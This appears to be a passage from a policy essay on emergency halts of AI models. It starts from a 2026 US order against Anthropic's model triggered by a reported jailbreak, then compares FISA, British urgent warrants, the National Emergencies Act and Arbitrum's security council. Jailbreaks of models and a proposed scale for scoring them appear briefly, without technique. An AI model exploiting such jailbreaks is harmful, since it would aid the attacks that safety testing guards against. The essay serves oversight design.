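Two days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for mandatory tests of powerful models by qualified outsiders. According to Just Security, he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should be able to block a model the tests found too risky. He also wanted "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

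Rozenshtein argues that if the US government wants to switch powerful models on and off as national security assets, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. He describes the June letter as lacking any standard and based on disputed facts and personality clashes. Even a justified order issued this way would leave companies just as unsure what might trigger the next one, so his argument does not depend on who was right about the jailbreak.

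The suspicion of favouritism comes from an earlier dispute. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and said it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful in August, but that ruling did not concern the export order.

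Some evidence also suggests that the order was not simply a vendetta. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic. Two weeks later, the government also pressured OpenAI over the security of its new GPT-5.6 models, and OpenAI limited their initial release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately. Without a published standard, it is hard to tell whether the different treatment reflected different risks.

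Hoefer describes two standards that the government could adopt. One would restrict a model only if it let attackers do substantially more than they already could with other tools. The other would restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if similar models were available. If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, the June order looks weak under the first standard, but those tests hardly matter under the second. Hoefer thinks the broader standard should be taken seriously, because nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread. But the broader standard would produce more wrongful halts, because nearly every advanced model has some ability that an official could call sensitive.

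Anthropic has proposed a scale for the narrower problem of judging jailbreaks. It would score how much new ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Approvers could use the scores to choose between a patch, a partial halt and a full halt. Who does the scoring would matter as much as the scale, because Anthropic and the government would surely have scored Amazon's finding very differently for new ability. Amazon, whose report led to the June order, is helping Anthropic draft the scale, along with Microsoft, Google and other partners.

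## Whether expiry and later review restrain emergency powers

If the June order had expired after six hours, Fable 5 might have returned within a day, but officials might instead have signed another order or used a different law. Several existing rules let someone act first and face review later, and their records give some idea of when such limits hold. None of the four cases below involves AI compute. Two concern secret surveillance, one presidential powers, and one a digital money network.

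### Seven days for the Attorney General

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) covers wiretaps and other electronic surveillance that American agencies use to gather foreign intelligence at home. A judge normally has to approve the surveillance first, but in an emergency the Attorney General can start it alone. govinfo's *Issuance of order*, the official text of the relevant section, gives these steps:

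1. The Attorney General reasonably determines that there is an emergency, that there is no time to get a court order, and that the facts would justify one.
2. The Attorney General, or someone acting for them, tells a judge at the time of the decision.
3. The government applies for an order as soon as practicable, and within seven days at the latest.
4. Without an order, surveillance stops when officials have the information they wanted, when the judge refuses, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

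If the judge refuses, the government also can't use the information it gathered in any court or official proceeding. It can't use what it learned about Americans in any other way without their consent, unless the information points to a threat of death or serious injury. An Attorney General who expects a refusal therefore has little reason to start. But the Attorney General also checks whether officials obey this ban, which weakens it.

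The same section gives a more junior decision-maker a shorter emergency power. When a foreigner whom an agency was lawfully watching abroad is found to be in the United States, the agency's head can continue the surveillance for up to 72 hours if stopping it would threaten someone's life or safety. The agency head must promptly notify the Attorney General, who can end the surveillance or continue it under the seven-day power. After that, only a judge can extend it, for up to a year. Authority over an AI halt could pass from a duty officer to a minister and then to a court in much the same way, but over hours rather than days.

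Congress has extended the emergency period from 24 hours in the original Act to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008. Each extension gave officials more time to prepare a proper application, but it also let unapproved surveillance run longer.

Outsiders cannot easily learn how often judges overturn these decisions. The Attorney General must tell congressional committees how often officials used the emergency power and how many of those uses judges later approved or refused, according to govinfo. These reports have often been secret, although the government has since released some, including one from the Attorney General (2005). The Department of Justice's public report for 2025 counts final, filed applications, so it would leave out any draft that officials withdrew or rewrote after a judge objected.

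The best-known failure of FISA happened outside its procedures. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration intercepted international calls and messages involving people in the United States without going to the surveillance court, if it believed one party had links to al Qaeda. The Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Surveillance Modernization Act, as Passed by the House of Representatives* explains that the administration claimed constitutional and statutory authority, and argued that FISA lacked the necessary speed and agility. But FISA already let the Attorney General act before a judge did. A judge of that court issued orders for such interception in January 2007.

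### Three working days in Britain

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 normally requires two approvals before the most intrusive surveillance can begin, one from the minister or senior officer who issues the warrant and one from a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. In urgent cases, surveillance can begin with only the issuer's approval. *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases* (2018), the section of the Act on intercepting communications, requires the issuer to inform a commissioner, who must decide whether to approve the warrant by the end of the third working day after it was issued.

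If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and nobody can renew it. The commissioner can also order officials to destroy the material they have collected. Even if the commissioner never answers, an urgent warrant lapses after five working days unless somebody renews it.

Because the British limit counts only working days, the wait can be much longer than three days. A commissioner had until the end of 9 April 2026 to review a warrant issued on 2 April, the Thursday before Easter. That is about as long as the American limit, even though the British limit sounds less than half as long.

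The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) publishes yearly figures on these powers. The table uses figures from the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Equipment interference means getting into someone's phone or computer to obtain information.

| Power | Warrants approved in 2024 | Urgent | Refused, urgent or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 (8.6%) | 1 |
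| Targeted equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 (18.7%) | 8 |

The report does not say how many of the nine refusals concerned urgent warrants. IPCO has asked authorities for this number on its annual return form, so it could probably publish it. Even if all nine refusals concerned urgent warrants, commissioners would have overturned only about 1% of urgent decisions.

A refusal rate below 1% could mean that officials rarely issue a bad urgent warrant because they know a judge will read it, or that judges seldom question what officials tell them. If 5% of the 829 urgent warrants were unjustified, commissioners who caught them all would have refused about 41, at least four times as many as they did. So either far fewer than 5% were unjustified or the commissioners missed most of them, and readers can't tell which from the published figures. An AI halt law could settle the same question about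 its own reviewers by requiring a second panel to re-examine some cases without knowing the first result, or by requiring drills to include invented false alarms.

The number of refusals also understates what reviewers do. In 93 cases across all the powers in 2024, commissioners asked for more information, and most of these cases ended with a better explanation or a revised application that they could approve. This works well before surveillance starts, but once an urgent warrant is in force, a revision can improve only the remaining days of surveillance.

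Some evidence suggests that officials use urgent procedures more than they should. In 2024 IPCO raised concerns about the growing number of requests for communications data, such as who called whom and when, that authorities had marked with a priority level meant only for urgent operational needs. These requests follow different rules from warrants, but in both cases officials may be tempted to claim urgency because it gets them a quicker answer.

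The use of urgent interception warrants rose before judges started reviewing them. In July 2016 the Interception of Communications Commissioner (2016) reported 80 urgent warrants out of 3,059, or about 2.5%. IPCO counted 341 in 2017. Judicial review of interception began in the second half of 2018, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. There were 264 urgent warrants in 2024, fewer than in 2017 but more than three times the 80 reported in 2016. Review may have discouraged some unnecessary urgent warrants, but threats and police methods also changed in those years, so the figures alone can't prove it.

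### A year that the president can renew

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 includes both an expiry rule and a role for Congress, yet it has restrained presidents very little. Declaring a national emergency gives a president access to special powers in other laws, such as the power to impose economic sanctions. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. The president can do this every year without anyone's approval.

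Most of the several dozen emergencies in force are the basis for sanctions. President Carter declared the oldest, over Iran, in November 1979, and it was still in force 45 years later. Some of these emergencies may well deserve to continue, but the annual deadline doesn't test whether they do, because the president both holds the power and reviews the need for it.

Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a different law, that Congress cannot overrule the executive this way. In 1985 Congress replaced its original power with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If everyone votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The current law makes an emergency very hard to stop from the start, unlike Ackerman's rising majorities, which would make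 one harder to continue as time passed.

Congress tested the new rule in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted to end the emergency in February and the Senate in March, and both did so again in September. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress overrode neither veto. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution and had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

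The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency, but Congress largely ignored this duty for decades. Other provisions set deadlines for handling a resolution once a member has introduced one. In March 2025 the House stopped the clock on resolutions to end the emergencies declared on 1 February, which the president had used to justify tariffs, by adopting a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days for those resolutions. A time limit that a chip enforces by counting its clock cycles would be harder to evade, provided that nobody can change the chip's firmware.

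### Nine signatures on Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a blockchain network, a shared record of transactions that runs on top of a larger one called Ethereum. People who hold its tokens vote on changes to its software. They also elect a Security Council of 12 members, any nine of whom can change the software immediately in an emergency. Of the four cases, this is the closest to shared control of AI compute, because a quorum has the power to intervene in a running computer system.

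Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* limits this power to a "true security emergency", such as a serious flaw that threatens the network. The council must publish a full report on what it did and why "at an appropriate time" after the danger has passed. Its actions don't expire, and no vote has to confirm them. Token holders can reverse an action or take away the power, but an ordinary vote to do either usually takes at least 42 days from the preliminary poll until the result takes effect.

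The constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three people on the council. Four members can block a 9-of-12 vote, so this limit prevents any one organisation from holding a veto. Removing a member early requires the votes of nine council members, or a token-holder vote with sufficient turnout and at least five-sixths of the votes cast in favour. Six of the 12 seats come up for election each year.

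Public accounts of three emergency actions give some or all of the timing. The May times are British.

| Action | Council told | Members sign | Action takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of two flaws, September 2024 | 18 September | From the evening of the 21st to the evening of the 22nd | 25 September |
| Freeze of stolen funds, April 2026 | Not published | Not published | Late on 20 April in New York, about two days after the theft |
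| Repair of one flaw, May 2026 | 22 May, 00:24 | 24 May, between 18:10 and 18:50 | 24 May, 18:50 |

In the May case, signing took at most 40 minutes out of more than 66 hours, or about 1%. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) shows that the rest went on reviewing the problem and preparing the repair. If people responded as in the earlier quorum example, in 20 minutes on average, nine of 12 would need about 25 minutes to sign. That invented average was therefore not far off, even for a Sunday evening.

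But the members had already had two days to think about it, so forty minutes is a fair estimate only of how long nine people need to sign something they have already agreed on. In September 2024, they signed as each of them finished checking the new software, and collecting enough signatures took about a day. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) says they then waited until the 25th so that people running the network's computers could update them. Neither flaw was under attack at the time, and anyone exploiting the May flaw would have faced a seven-day wait during which the council could step in.

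The April action came closer to a halt order. On 18 April thieves took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a financial service on Ethereum, and moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum. The Arbitrum Security Council froze 30,766 ETH, Ethereum's currency, worth about $71 million. It briefly changed the network's software so that it could send a transfer as if it were the thief, moved the money to an address nobody could use, and restored the old software. The council's post dates the freeze to 11:26 pm on 21 April, New York time. But The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours before that, so the freeze must have happened on the 20th.

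Two days is slow for a group that can act without delay. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes one council member describing "countless hours of debates" on technical, practical, ethical and political questions. The council's post gives no start date for those debates, so readers can't tell whether finding the money or agreeing to freeze it took longer.

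The freeze also had no end date. Only a further decision by token holders could release the money, and other people claimed it before they made one. A court order of 1 May restricted the network from moving the funds because of unpaid judgments connected with North Korea. A week later, 91% of votes in a preliminary poll favoured releasing the money to a fund for victims of the theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). A judge in Manhattan then allowed a transfer to Aave, a lending service that the theft had damaged, but yyctrader's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that the court's restrictions would still apply to the money after the transfer.

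Token holders mostly praised the freeze, and the vote to pay the victims endorsed its purpose. Several supporters of the freeze still asked the council to publish criteria for using this power again. During the later debate on releasing the money, recorded in Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP*, one voter asked for a standing policy on funds the council freezes. Elections followed within weeks, and The Defiant's *Arbitrum DAO Elects Six New Security Council Members Amid Ongoing Kelp Fallout* reports that six new members won seats. The elections were due anyway, so they were not a punishment for the freeze.

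### Who has to act for the power to continue

The clearest difference among the four cases is what happens if the reviewer does nothing:

| Case | Time limit | Reviewer | If the reviewer does nothing | How often used | How often overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISA emergency surveillance | 7 days | A judge | Surveillance ends | Reported to Congress | Reported to Congress |
| Urgent British warrants | Decision by the third working day | A judicial commissioner | The warrant lapses after five working days unless renewed | 829 in 2024, for two powers | At most 9 |
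| US national emergencies | 1 year, renewable | Congress | The president can renew | Several dozen in force | Rarely |
| Arbitrum emergency actions | None | Token holders | The action stands | Three with some published timing | None of the three |

Under FISA, the government must persuade a judge within a week or stop, whereas the National Emergencies Act puts the burden on those who want the emergency to end, and they usually need the president's agreement. An AI halt that continued until a court cancelled it, as one could under the Kill Switch Act, would be closer to the National Emergencies Act model, even if it were labelled temporary in the law.

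Requiring somebody else's approval also works only if the holder of the power can't keep starting again or choose a friendlier reviewer. In Britain, a warrant can't be renewed once approval has been refused. Since 2024, FISA has required that a request to extend surveillance of an American normally go back to the judge who approved it. FISA's emergency section doesn't expressly forbid a second emergency decision after a refusal, but the Attorney General would struggle to claim that the same facts justified an order a judge had just denied. Sending every repeat order against one AI company to the same approvers would have a similar effect, because they would recognise reused evidence.

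An official may also avoid the limits by using another law, as the Bush administration did with surveillance. If Congress created a power to halt AI that expired after six hours but left the export rules unchanged, a Commerce Department official who expected the approvers to refuse could send another letter like the one in June, with no end date. A law could prevent this by making the temporary procedure the only way to order an emergency halt, although a president might still claim constitutional authority to ignore it.

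Software can enforce expiry against a council that wants to keep its power. ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, has a security council that can cancel decisions the DAO's members have voted for. If attackers captured the council, they could cancel every attempt to remove them, so the code lets anyone take away the council's power after two years. A chip that restarts by itself when an emergency order ends uses the same idea, since it needs no cooperation from the person who ordered the halt.

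### What the reviewer can see

A deadline does little good if the reviewer has to rely on the official's account. In FISA cases the judge hears only from the government, because telling the target would defeat the purpose of the surveillance. In April 2024 Congress ordered the Attorney General to issue procedures for checking case files, so that applications about Americans would be accurate and complete. Judges can't easily check the files themselves in a few days.

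IPCO has much wider access, but in 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The Commissioner objected and received them in September 2024. A delay that long damages even a yearly inspection. For a six-hour halt, withholding the logs until the next morning would prevent the review altogether. Approvers would therefore need access to the evidence before any emergency, and a rule that an order lapses if the holder withholds it.

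Review of an AI halt has an advantage over review of surveillance because the approvers will hear from both sides. The company knows at once that somebody has stopped its chips, and it has a strong incentive to send the approvers its own logs and argue that the alarm is false. Its account will be one-sided, like the government's. The approvers could also hear from hospitals and other users, who would never appear in a surveillance case.

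The reviewer also needs funding that doesn't depend on pleasing the people it reviews. The Home Secretary, one of the ministers who issue British warrants, allocated IPCO £15.31 million for 2025/26, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections. Other public bodies also faced cuts, and nothing suggests that this one was a reprisal. But an AI review office that found against a minister shortly before a budget decision could reasonably fear a reprisal.

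Reviewers may also need practice to judge well. British commissioners considered more than 6,000 interception and equipment interference warrants in 2024. If officials ordered four AI halts a year and one in 20 was improper, reviewers would see an improper one about once every five years. They would need regular drills to stay competent, and it would take decades to judge their work from statistics like those of Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

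### What misuse costs the person who ordered it

The surveillance rules deter misuse mainly by taking away what the official gained. A prosecutor can't use the recordings, or a commissioner has them destroyed. This works because surveillance is usually valuable only if somebody can use the results later.

An improper halt, such as one timed to spoil a company's product launch, may have served its purpose before anyone reviews it. Let G be what the official stands to gain from an improper halt, r the chance that a review proves the misuse, and F the penalty. A purely self-interested official will hold back only if

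r × F > G.

If reviewers prove misuse in one case out of five, the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter misuse. Better access to evidence raises r and so reduces the penalty needed. If reviewers could prove four cases out of five, a penalty of just over 1.25 times the gain would be enough.

Heavier penalties will also delay some justified halts, because an honest duty officer who might lose a career over a false alarm will wait for more evidence. It would be safer to punish officials for lying to the approvers, hiding evidence or acting for an improper purpose, but not for honest mistakes. Public funds could still compensate the company for some of its losses without making the officer afraid to act.

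Arbitrum's penalties would be weak in this respect. Voters can refuse to re-elect a council member, but the election may come a year or more after the action, and removing a member sooner takes a five-sixths majority. But council members do act in public, and people could see exactly how they had altered the software. A signed halt order that the company was free to publish would give outsiders a similar record.

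### What a later ruling cannot give back

Owners get frozen money back when it is released, though its value may have changed and they could not use it in the meantime. Destroying recordings stops officials from using them, though the people who listened may still remember what they heard. A ruling that a halt was wrongful cannot give back the hours when a clinic had no scheduling system or a company could not serve its customers. Later review can compensate them and deter the next mistake, but only a shorter halt reduces the loss itself.

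The surveillance deadlines are therefore far too long to copy. If a wrongful halt costs $10 million an hour and acting first on a true alarm saves $100 million, as assumed earlier, a seven-day halt on a false alarm would cost $1.68 billion. An official would need to be 94% sure before acting alone, compared with 37.5% for a six-hour limit. A British-style deadline would be nearly as bad over a weekend. If an official ordered a halt at noon on Friday, the reviewer would have until the end of Wednesday, 132 hours later, and the official would need to be 93% sure.

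Surveillance officials can wait days because each decision affects a limited number of people, most of whom lose no service while a judge considers the case. Approvers for AI compute shutdowns would have to decide within hours, including on nights, weekends and holidays.

Review can also come too late when fraudsters trick the people who hold the emergency power. On 1 April 2026 thieves took about $285 million from Drift Protocol, a trading platform that had its own security council. Travers Smith describes how they posed as a trading firm, met people from the project at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own to win trust. They eventually got council members to sign what amounted to a blank cheque in advance. The platform imposed no delay between approval and action, and the thieves emptied its accounts in 12 minutes. A group that tricked the approvers of an AI switch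 in the same way could stop the chips just as fast, and a six-hour limit would only cap how long the chips stayed off.
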